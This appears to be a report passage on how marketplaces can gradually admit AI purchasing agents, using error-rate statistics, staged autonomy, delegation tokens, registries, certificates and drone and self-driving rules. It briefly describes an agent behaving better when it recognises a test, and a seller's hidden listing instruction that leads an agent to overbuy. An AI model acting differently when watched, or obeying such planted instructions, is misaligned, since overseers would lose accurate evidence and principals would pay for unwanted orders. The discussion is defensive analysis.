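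Common events are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and the same fleet could show that it meets that benchmark by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month. A trial can measure how often the purchasing agent orders the wrong size of glove, but it can't establish that the agent will almost never leak the practice's account details. The marketplace should therefore withhold access to those details however good the agent's record is.

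Comparing an agent with a person takes far more evidence than a run of orders without mistakes. If an office manager gets 1 order in 100 wrong, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that the agent would need about 12,400 orders to show that it makes 20% fewer mistakes. This figure assumes that the manager's error rate is known exactly, but few small businesses have measured it.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot prove safety before release. They recommend other kinds of tests, pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. The same reasoning supports staged admission, which lets a host collect evidence while limiting harm.

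### Confidence about a limited future

A host usually needs enough confidence in an agent's error rate to cover only the next few months, after which it can reassess. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, developed a method for establishing this short-term confidence, using self-driving vehicles as their example.

The assessor first estimates the probability that the system has no relevant faults. This estimate has to come from design reviews and earlier tests. After the system has run for a while without an accident, the assessor assumes the worst case, in which any remaining faults are rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The assessor then calculates how much longer the system can run before the chance of an accident passes a chosen limit. Bishop and colleagues call this period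 the "confidence horizon".

The result depends strongly on the estimated chance, before any operation, that the system has no faults. If that chance is 92%, we can have 95% confidence in an accident-free future for five times as much operation as the system has already completed. If it is 50%, the same confidence covers only a fifth as much, and if it is 7%, only 4%. After 299 clean orders, the purchasing agent could therefore place about 1,500 more orders in the first case, 60 in the second, and 12 in the third.

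Even the lowest of these estimates may be too high for the quality of an agent's choices. Models failed Visa's shopping test so often that it would be hard to defend a claim that one of them never picks the wrong product. Bishop and colleagues likewise expect little confidence that cars on public roads are completely faultless, and they extend the method to systems with a small but non-zero failure rate. A high estimate makes more sense for a simple rule that ordinary software enforces, such as a $50 limit on orders at checkout.

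Growth shortens the horizon. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before a factory begins adding ten a month, at which point the horizon drops to 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon falls no lower than 15.4 months.

Software use can grow much faster than a vehicle fleet. Suppose 100 practices use an agent for a year without an error, and the host starts with the 92% estimate. That record supports 500 practice-years of further use. If 5,000 practices then adopt the agent overnight, they will use up those 500 practice-years in about five weeks. With the 50% estimate, the record would cover a day and a half of use. Hosts should therefore set separate gates for how many customers an agent serves and what it may do for each customer.

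The method also can't justify the first order, since there is no past operation to count. Sellers bear part of the risk of that order without having agreed to the experiment. The justification for starting has to come from prior tests and a cap low enough that a failure would do little harm.

### When a good record misleads

All of these calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. An agent that has reordered the same gloves 299 times has shown almost nothing about how it judges an unfamiliar seller. An average score can also hide a weakness in one respect. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a scheme for giving agents more autonomy as they learn from a professional. When Weber and Taneja moved requests to a new topic area in a small test, the average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for practical next steps fell to 0.770. The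 exact numbers deserve little weight because the test used 40 to 60 prompts for each arm, relied on another AI model as judge, and reported no confidence intervals.

The marketplace can reduce this problem by collecting evidence about the agent's next-stage decisions before promoting it. While the agent places small orders alone, it could also propose purchases from new sellers for the manager to check. Her corrections would then cover the kind of decision the agent would make alone after promotion.

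Updates also interrupt an agent's record. If a provider changes the model every month, a practice that places three orders a week will complete about 13 orders with each version. Restarting the count each time would make promotion impossible, but ignoring the update would credit the new version with the old one's conduct. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on reusing evidence from earlier versions of vehicle software. One method carries the evidence over by assuming that the change was an improvement. Another combines the earlier record with prior confidence that the software has no faults, which helps when there is little data on the new version. Both assumptions are difficult to justify for an AI agent, because an update that improves most tasks can still make one worse.

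*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services, requires a new test after every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. A company that controls the agent can do this, but a marketplace may not know that an outside provider has changed the model unless the provider is required to report it.

Pooled records have a different weakness. They help measure everyday mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence against a shared fault that has not yet had a chance to appear. If 5,000 practices use copies of one agent, their 15,000 orders in a week all come from the same version and meet much the same listings and prices. Suppose the agent misreads a date format that suppliers use only in January. Error-free orders in October would be no evidence about that fault, and in January thousands of practices could receive wrong orders at once.

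*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses what clean runs prove when an assessor doubts their independence. If there is some chance that the software is faultless, further clean runs do not reduce confidence, but in one of the cases it analyses confidence levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ₂),

where θ is the prior chance of faultlessness, *b* is the failure rate to rule out and φ₂ expresses the doubt about independence. With θ at 0.3, φ₂ at 0.1 and a very small *b*, the ceiling is about 75%, however long the clean run continues. If the assessor gives faultlessness no chance at all, more clean runs can eventually lower confidence. A plausible reason is that an extremely long clean run starts to look like a sign that the runs were not independent.

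An agent might also recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently. If it recognises 80% of 299 test orders and takes special care over them, only about 60 orders reflect its ordinary conduct, and the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1% to about 5%. AWS mixes artificial cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of live traffic to detect anomalies. These cases reveal an agent's ordinary conduct only if it cannot tell them from real ones, and AWS does not report whether agents can.

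Real orders at a low stage avoid some of this difficulty, since they are not tests. But an agent can still see that the amounts are small, and so can a dishonest principal, who may behave perfectly at $50 an order until the limit is high enough to be worth abusing. The failure-rate formula doesn't apply to someone who chooses when to fail. To guard against deliberate abuse, the marketplace has to rely on deposits, caps and knowing whom to pursue.

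### How users widen access

People already give agents more freedom the longer they use them, usually without any calculation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the increase is weak evidence that experienced users pay closer attention. A user who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approval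 even if attention stayed the same.

The figures also don't show that experience with the agent justified the additional freedom. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some users may just have taken a while to change the setting. People who found the agent unreliable may have left before their 750th session. The approval and interruption figures come from a single product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work, where they can often undo a bad change.

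A marketplace should be careful about treating a customer's trust in an agent as evidence for promoting it. Programmers who stop checking their agent mostly risk their own time and code, but if the office manager stops checking hers, sellers bear some of the harm from its mistakes.

### Two schemes for promotion

Weber and Taneja replace this informal process with written conditions. They grade each skill separately, so an agent might reorder gloves without approval but still need approval to choose a new seller. At the start, the agent only observes. Once a person authorises it, it drafts work in isolation, and a supervisor reviews every draft. At the next level, its drafts can lead to real actions only after a person approves them. At the highest level, it acts alone under continuous monitoring.

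After the observation period, each promotion depends on recent windows of consecutive outputs. The share of outputs that a person had to correct must be lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed threshold. If a validated quality scorer exists, a set proportion of outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic if corrections become too frequent or requests differ too much from familiar ones. To regain the higher level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

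Suppose each window contains 20 baskets. The office manager corrected four baskets three windows ago and one in the latest window. If the threshold is 5%, the agent meets both conditions on corrections. But with one correction in 20, the true rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. The window would need to be much longer before the agent placed expensive orders alone.

Read literally, the requirement for improvement would also block the promotion of an agent that has never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't be lower than it was three windows ago. A low rate may also result from approval fatigue, which Weber and Taneja would check for with planted errors.

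Their pilot tested whether structured preparation improved the agent's answers, and whether a change of method restored quality after the topics shifted. Both results were positive, but the pilot did not test these promotion rules, so it does not show that agents promoted under them later make fewer serious mistakes.

The AWS design gives each agent a single score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list. In the second tier it can write, but high-risk actions need human approval. In the third it can execute and modify while the system flags anomalies. In the fourth it has full access, with checks only afterwards.

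To move up a tier, an agent must keep its score five points above the next tier's minimum for the full window of 50 actions. This margin stops an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. An agent moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a separate minimum or the system detects an attempt to plant hostile instructions. Software outside the agent enforces the tier, and an emergency stop can block all the agent's tools, typically within seconds.

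The rules for demotion are more convincing than those for promotion. Fifty clean tasks rule out only error rates above about 5.8%, which is poor evidence for full access. An agent can also complete 50 reading actions very quickly, and these are weak evidence that it can write safely. The weighted score can also promote an agent that makes frequent mistakes. If each component runs from 0 to 100, an agent that got 42 of its last 50 orders right and scored perfectly on everything else would reach 96, enough for the highest tier, despite getting about one order in six wrong. The separate safety minimum might not catch this, because an agent can order the wrong gloves without breaking any safety rule.

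AWS presents the scheme as an architecture that customers can build with its products, and it reports no trial results. A marketplace could copy the immediate demotion and the outside enforcement, but it would struggle to copy the score. Some components of the score require access to the agent's reasoning, and the release tests require control over its updates. A marketplace has neither for a stranger's agent. It would need the provider or an independent assessor to supply the information missing from its own records.

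## What can an agent's identity and certificate prove?

An agent's good record helps a marketplace only if the marketplace can tell that the agent placing an order is the one that earned the record. It cannot tell this from the office manager's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists what a host should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action in question. Extensions of existing login technology could do much of this for a single agent. They work less well when agents delegate to other agents, and they give the host no independent evidence of how well an agent does its work. Certificates are meant to supply some of that evidence.

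### Signed requests

A user-agent string is poor proof of identity, since any program can copy another program's string. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's provider generates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key. The marketplace uses the published key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the signed parts of the request. If the signature also covers the time and a number used only once, the marketplace can recognize and reject an old order resent by an eavesdropper.

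Web Bot Auth applies this method to automated web traffic. It is a proposal developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. A bot signs its requests, and the website checks the signatures against keys that the bot's operator publishes. The marketplace could then distinguish a provider's real agent from an impostor using the same name. It could not tell from the signature alone which customer the agent is shopping for, and an agent could still leave the signature off and pose as a human customer.

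Hosts therefore have to make signing worthwhile. Chan and colleagues suggested "agent channels", separate entrances to a service for agents only, with simpler pages and higher rate limits than the entrance for people. They warned that the opportunity might be brief, because agents struggled with websites built for people but could soon handle them. Assistants such as Comet and Muse now shop on ordinary retail sites, so hosts can no longer count on convenience alone to bring agents to a separate entrance.

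### How a person delegates to an agent

South and colleagues build on the OAuth 2.0 standard and its extension, OpenID Connect. With OAuth 2.0, someone can let a calendar app read their flight bookings without giving it their airline password. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is.

The office manager signs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google that confirms its users' identities. She registers the purchasing agent there and gives it permission to act for her. The agent can then present three tokens, which are small signed files. The user token identifies the manager, as in an ordinary login. The agent token contains a unique identifier for the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The delegation token, which the manager signs, contains the agent's permissions, an expiry date and references to the other two tokens.

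Those references stop a thief from attaching the manager's permission to a different agent. When an order arrives, the marketplace checks the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together and compares the order with the permissions. The marketplace can let the agent buy gloves but not change the practice's bank details.

The description of an agent in its token can matter as much as its name. South and colleagues describe a hypothetical text-only agent that advises a doctor through a telemedicine portal. The portal treats the agent as if it had all of a doctor's abilities and sends it a file that includes a video assessment. The agent cannot process the video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it has not used all the information. If the token had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested a human review. Similarly, a purchasing agent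 that cannot read images might miss a glove size that appears only in a photograph.

Permissions work best as precise rules that ordinary software can apply, but most people would rather write something like "keep us stocked with the usual supplies, but nothing expensive". South and colleagues propose that a language model translate such instructions into a list of permitted resources, which the user corrects and approves. The manager might approve three product categories, sellers the practice has used before and a limit of $50 an order. This is a sensible compromise, but she may overlook a mistake in the translation, and an attacker may manipulate the model. The list will also go out of date as the practice's needs change.

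The scheme also has drawbacks for the user. The manager may have to authorise the agent separately at every shop, much as people log in to each account when they set up a new email program. The identity provider can also see where the agent goes and build a detailed picture of the practice's business. Verifiable credentials would reveal less. These are signed statements that the holder can present without going through a central provider each time, and they can disclose one fact, such as that the practice is a registered business, while withholding the rest. But OpenID Connect has better-tested methods for renewing and revoking access, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

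### Expiry, revocation and reversal

A valid signature does not show that a permission is still in force. If the manager withdraws the agent's authority at noon, a marketplace that checks only the signature will keep accepting orders until the token expires. The marketplace could check with the issuer on every order, but this adds delay and gives the issuer a log of the agent's purchases. Short-lived tokens reduce the problem. At the small-orders stage, where spending is capped at $150 a week, someone who steals a 90-day token could spend about $2,000 before it expires. With a 15-minute token, the thief could normally spend no more than $150.

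Another approach keeps the credential away from the agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes systems in which a secure vault stores the credential and gives the agent only a reference to it, called a handle. A thief who copies the agent's data does not get the credential, and the owner can end the agent's access by cancelling the handle. This does not help if an outsider tricks the agent into using the handle.

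Revocation also doesn't cancel orders the agent has already placed. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", standard procedures for reversing an agent's actions. Sellers may resist them because frequent cancellations make demand hard to predict. Easy reversal could also make users and providers less careful, since someone else would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance and offering them only to users who pay a premium or part of each loss. On a marketplace, sellers would probably have to receive some of that money, since they pack the orders and take back the goods.

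### When agents delegate to other agents

OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that there is only one step of delegation. According to *AI Identity*, when companies apply it to agents unchanged, the agent either reuses the person's own token, so nobody can tell the two apart, or gets a permanent key with far too many permissions.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require a service to validate every step in a delegation chain and confirm that no step adds permissions. It also recommends time limits and lets a host set a maximum chain length.

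For example, the manager might let the purchasing agent spend up to $200 per order in three product categories. The agent might then give a helper permission to read glove prices for one hour. When the helper contacts the marketplace, it would check that the manager authorised the agent and that the agent authorised the helper. The marketplace would reject any order from the helper, because the helper is only allowed to read prices.

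Tracing a chain of several agents back to the original person is difficult across companies because every service has to understand and trust every link. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard could do this in a way that each service along the chain could verify. For now, a cautious marketplace would let helper agents read listings but would accept orders only from the agent that the manager authorised directly.

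### A person who answers for the agent

Even a complete chain of tokens can leave the legal position unclear. Suppose a receptionist at the dental practice, who has a valid login but no authority to spend money, sets up an agent with a $5,000 budget. Every signature would be genuine, but the practice might reasonably say it never agreed to the purchases.

Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for linking an agent, or its actions, to a person or company that the law recognises. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. The person's name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there is a legal reason to, as internet service providers do in criminal investigations. This privacy matters because someone who uses an agent to contact a journalist about their employer could lose a great deal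 by being identifiable, even though a dental practice would lose little.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a much more elaborate version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person's authority was valid. AULA would therefore register each agent as a "legal object" and tie it to an identified person or company.

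An agent's registration would include a document like a birth certificate, recording the agent's owner and the circumstances of its creation. A separate mandate would set out what the agent may do, when it must refer a decision to a person and how its owner can shut it down. Before each legally significant act, software attached to the agent would check the act against these documents. It could then allow the act, refuse it, or refer it to a responsible person or a central control system for a decision. The marketplace and the practice could also agree on terms, which the software on both sides would apply.

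The public registry would record little beyond events such as registration and changes of ownership. People could search it by agent but not by owner's name, and nobody could alter or delete an entry without detection. The detailed record of what the agent did would stay in a private system open only to the parties concerned. The registry would not have to show an agent's current status, so looking up the purchasing agent might not reveal that the practice revoked it five minutes ago. Notice of the revocation would travel through the control systems to the software on both sides.

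The main benefit for sellers would be knowing whom to pursue when something goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues point out that companies, road vehicles and ships on international voyages already have to register, even though registration does not prevent every harm they might cause. If only registered agents could trade, no seller would have to deal with an agent whose owner had dissolved or never existed as a legal person. A host would also admit a copy of an agent only if the copy's credential derived from a registered agent, so the practice could not escape responsibility by letting a short-lived helper place the order.

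A written mandate could also serve as evidence in court. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading software, a pricing error led to cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the trades and looked at what the programmer had known. A dissenting judge would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error. Blycha and colleagues argue that a record of what the owner authorised and what the software did would help under either test.

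South and colleagues describe another doctrine that makes such records valuable. Under "apparent authority", a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider believes the agent had permission, even if the principal never gave it. It is still uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents, but a seller who had seen a $50 limit in the agent's token would find it hard to argue that a $500 order looked authorised.

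AULA has several weaknesses, some of which Blycha and colleagues list. Its benefits depend on how many agents register, and it does not stop an unregistered agent from breaking into a device. They don't examine how a recorded mandate would affect an owner's liability to third parties. They also leave open who should govern the registry, what threats it must withstand, what legislation it needs and how to validate it empirically. They want the registry to be independent of every company that operates agents, yet a private company, Nooriam, developed the protocols and currently looks after them.

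The closest evidence offered comes from Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who tested a simpler layer of control software for government advice. Across roughly 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved the output of all four models they tried. But they limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded systems that act. The results make it more plausible that rules outside a model can improve its output, but they provide little evidence on whether a legal registry would reduce harm from purchasing agents.

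### What is certified?

An agent's identity shows the marketplace whose agent it is dealing with. A *certificate* is a statement by an identified body that a given version of an agent met a given standard for given conditions. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks whether a system complies with regulations. A certificate is so only as useful as the rules behind it. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards barely covered autonomy or uncertainty, if at all.

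Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers and considering how to certify each. They also argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car might break the speed limit because its data contains the wrong limit or because it is avoiding a crash, and the second may not be a fault at all. Similarly, the purchasing agent might buy more expensive gloves because it misread a price or because the cheaper ones had sold out, and a log of completed orders would not show which.

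Proposals for certifying AI differ in what they cover. *Certified Safe* (2024) would certify models through a process based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft types. It would apply to any model whose planned training would use more than a large, set amount of computation. Before training, the developer would need permission based on safety and security measures and on estimates of how the model's abilities will develop. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" with the conditions for its legal use, along with instructions for keeping it safe after release.

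Gates like these make it harder for a developer to postpone safety questions until a model is finished and expensive to abandon. But *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it is difficult to list every requirement and design reliable experiments to test them. A certificate would also leave out much of what a marketplace operator needs to know. A small model below the threshold would have no certificate but could still order four thousand gloves, and a certified model could be part of an agent with badly designed tools and too many permissions.

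*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. Each certificate covers the whole agent, with a specific model, prompts and tools. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent will not exceed that level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

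Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a user gives basic approvals, then advice, and then more active help until it does. The level depends on how much help the agent needed. This seems to mix up caution with competence. An agent that refuses to order without approval would fail the first round, as it should, but so would one that confidently orders the wrong gloves. If the second agent passed only after a user corrected its choices, it could receive a low autonomy rating even though nothing makes it consult anyone in normal use.

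A certificate can also cover a provider, for example by confirming that a company runs only agents that have passed certain tests. Chan and colleagues note that this does not help when many users modify agents and run them themselves. They would attach certificates to individual instances of an agent, each of which works for one user and has its own tools and history. Such a certificate might confirm that the practice's agent has no access to bank transfers, or that it deletes sensitive information after use. Instance certificates would be the most useful kind for the marketplace, but also the hardest to issue in large numbers, and checking some claims would require access to private records.

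### When would a certificate lapse?

Of the certificates here, only autonomy certificates have a reasonably clear rule for updates. A change to the agent's technical specification or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. The other entries below are inferences from what each certificate covers.

| Change | Model certificate | Autonomy certificate | Provider certificate | Certificate for one customer's agent |
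|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Does not cover the new model | Needs renewal | Remains valid | Lapses |
| The provider adds a payment tool | Remains valid if the deployment card allows it | Needs renewal | Remains valid | Lapses |
| The marketplace starts selling on credit | Remains valid if the deployment card allows it | Probably needs renewal | Remains valid | Lapses if it covers payment |
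| The practice raises the budget | Remains valid | Probably remains valid | Remains valid | Lapses if it covers spending |
| The provider stops testing new agents | Remains valid | Remains valid for agents already certified | Lapses | Remains valid until the agent changes |

The broadest certificates last longest but give the least information about a particular order. If its model were updated monthly, the practice's agent would need a new certificate about every 13 orders. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. That is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which updates are minor, and a small prompt change can affect an agent's behaviour more than a new tool it rarely uses.

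The marketplace also has to know that it is dealing with the version of the agent that passed the test. Chan and colleagues leave this question open. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers could replace the model and keep presenting the old certificate. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* suggests that agents could supply attestation evidence, technical proof of what software is running. The marketplace could also require the agent token to include the model version and the certificate's expiry date, and return the agent to the proposing stage whenever the version is out of date or the certificate has expired.

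Certifiers can fail too. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. One plausible explanation is that easily obtained certificates appeal most to companies that customers would otherwise distrust. A marketplace should therefore track how often agents with each certificate cause returns or complaints, and stop accepting certificates that do not predict good conduct.

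### The shutdown of June 2026

A company that has not verified a fact about its users may have to block all of them when a rule depends on that fact. This happened with human users in June 2026, when a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

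Better identity checks might have kept the models available to American users, but they would not have shown whether the restriction was justified. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. To avoid the shutdown, Anthropic would also have had to verify the nationality of many people in advance, most of whom had done nothing wrong. If users already had verifiable credentials, these could reduce the intrusion by confirming their nationality without revealing their name or address.

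A marketplace could face a similar choice over agents. If one version of a purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong goods in thousands of accounts, the marketplace can suspend only that version, provided it has recorded each agent's provider and version. If it knows only that some of its traffic is automated, it may have to suspend every agent. If it cannot distinguish agents from people, it may have to stop taking orders from everyone. This is easier with agents in one respect, because a version number is much less sensitive than a person's nationality.

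### Valid credentials and a bad order

An agent can pass all these checks and still act against its principal's wishes. Suppose a dishonest seller hides an instruction in a product listing for AI agents to order as many boxes as they can. The practice's agent reads it and orders three $45 boxes of gloves that nobody needs. The signature is genuine, the delegation token covers gloves, the registry lists the practice as the owner, and the certificate is up to date. The checks would not have stopped the order, though they could help the practice complain afterwards.

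Certificates cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, because testing covers only a sample of what the agent may encounter. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be difficult even to put a useful limit on the chance of this happening, and that certificates should not include claims that nobody can support. Even a well-supported claim can allow many mistakes. If a certifier shows that an agent gets fewer than 1 order in 100 wrong, and 5,000 practices each place three orders a week, there could still be almost 150 wrong orders every week.

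Permissions offer firmer protection, but only if somebody enforces them. South and colleagues point out that users depend on other companies to enforce limits in those companies' systems. If the marketplace's checkout software never reads the $50 limit in the delegation token, a $500 order will go through. The signature on that order would prove only that the practice's agent sent it.

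## How are drones and self-driving cars admitted to shared airspace and roads?

Drones and self-driving cars pose much the same problem for regulators that purchasing agents pose for a marketplace. Most people who share the sky and roads with these machines did not choose them, and testing beforehand cannot show that the machines will never hurt anyone. Regulators admit them under narrow conditions and widen those conditions as they gather evidence. Many regulators treat teenage drivers the same way, and researchers have studied the results for decades.

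### Europe grades the flight

The European Union's Regulation 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. Flights in the *open* category need no prior approval. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and fly no higher than 120 metres, and it may not drop anything or carry dangerous goods. The *specific* category covers flights that exceed one of these limits, such as inspecting a long power line beyond the pilot's sight, and the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The *certified* category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers. For these, the authorities certify the drone and its operator and license the pilot, much as they do for ordinary aircraft.

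In the middle category, called "specific", operators generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from a group of national aviation authorities. The operator describes the planned flights, then scores the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below the route. Precautions such as a parachute can lower the score. If it stays above 7, the flight does not belong in the specific category.

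Next, the operator rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft on a scale from *a* to *d*. The ground score and air rating together determine an assurance level from I to VI, and each higher level has stricter requirements for training, maintenance and design. A flight with a ground score of 3 needs level II if its air rating is *b*, but level IV if it moves to busier airspace rated *c*.

The category therefore applies to each flight, and the same drone can be in the open category one day and the specific category the next. This resembles the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to match an agent's permissions to the task. Classifying by flight spares low-risk users almost all of the paperwork, but somebody has to assess each new kind of flight. The regulation partly solves this with a certificate for operators that can show they manage safety well, which lets them approve their own flights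 within its terms. This promotion is unusual because the operator gains the right to do the regulator's assessment as well as to fly.

### America is still waiting for a rule on distant flights

Small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a rule for aircraft of up to 55 pounds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) completed in 2016. A 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The pilot needs a certificate and must normally stay below 400 feet. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a chain of observers must also keep the drone in view throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants that operator a waiver.

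Most drones must also broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which gives an identifier for the drone, its position, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. An FAA spokesperson quoted in The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* compared Remote ID to a digital licence plate, and Chan and colleagues used the same comparison for AI agents. Both kinds of identification can be evaded, since a dishonest pilot can fly a drone that broadcasts nothing and an agent can leave its requests unsigned.

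Waivers let the FAA collect evidence, but each one covers a single operator. In the first phase of the agency's BEYOND trials, participants made more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the pilot's sight, and the FAA used the data in drafting a general rule (ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*). The totals do not include a count of accidents. Even if all 48,000 flights had been completed without a failure, they would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 16,000 flights.

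The general rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from sites with controlled access and boundaries that the FAA has approved, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The proposal has two stages. An operator with a permit could run only a limited fleet, up to 100 active drones for parcel delivery. A larger operator would need a certificate and a formal safety management system. The cap on fleet size addresses the problem Bishop and colleagues identified, that rapid growth can use up the confidence a good record has earned.

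The FAA has missed several dates for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) reports that an executive order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 and that the agency reopened the public consultation twice. A separate law set a deadline of 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July.

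The proposal's most disputed provision would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most crowded areas. Pilots who have flown safely for years without a transmitter would therefore have to buy one or take on a new duty to yield, for the benefit of drones that arrived after them. A marketplace would face a similar dispute if it made sellers rewrite their listings so that agents could read them.

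### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must still test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to put them into general use. The table lists the main conditions for ordinary cars, drawn from the new regulations and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

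| Permit | Who can step in | Evidence needed first | Passengers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver in the driver's seat | Tests under controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads | The public may ride free | Two years |
| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 test miles with a driver | The public may ride free | Two years |
| Deployment without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 driverless test miles | Paid rides need a further permit | Until the DMV suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up |

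Test companies must show that they could pay $5 million in damages and must identify every test vehicle, including its software version (California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). Heavy lorries, which the state previously excluded, need 500,000 miles in each phase. Carrying paying passengers in robotaxis is a separate stage, licensed by the California Public Utilities Commission. The new rules do not change the commission's requirements (Covington, 2026). A company needs the DMV's permit before it can get the commission's, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency.

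The mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. At the reported crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, an average human driver would have about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles. A system that crashed five times as often would have a 62% chance of finishing that distance without a crash. The miles mostly show that a company's vehicles have driven in ordinary traffic in the places where it wants to operate.

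The rest of the evidence has to come from a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover the hardware and software, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company also submits its record of collisions, hard braking and cars that became immobilized in traffic. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the case, but the company collects most of the data and writes the argument itself.

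Each deployment permit also sets an *operating domain*, the conditions under which the car may drive itself. The company must certify that its cars cannot operate in autonomous mode outside that domain. It needs new approval to enter a new area or type of road, raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles an hour, change its hours, use a different vehicle model, or drop a restriction such as one on bad weather. Each expansion normally requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case.

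A software update does not need new approval unless it brings one of the listed changes. By contrast, a change in an agent's specification can invalidate the autonomy certificate that Feng and colleagues propose. California also treats outdated software as a hazard, so a privately owned car may not drive itself until it has installed the available updates for safety, maps and traffic law. These rules make sense for a company that tests its updates well, but an update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once, and the DMV may learn of it only afterwards.

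### Cruise loses its driverless permits

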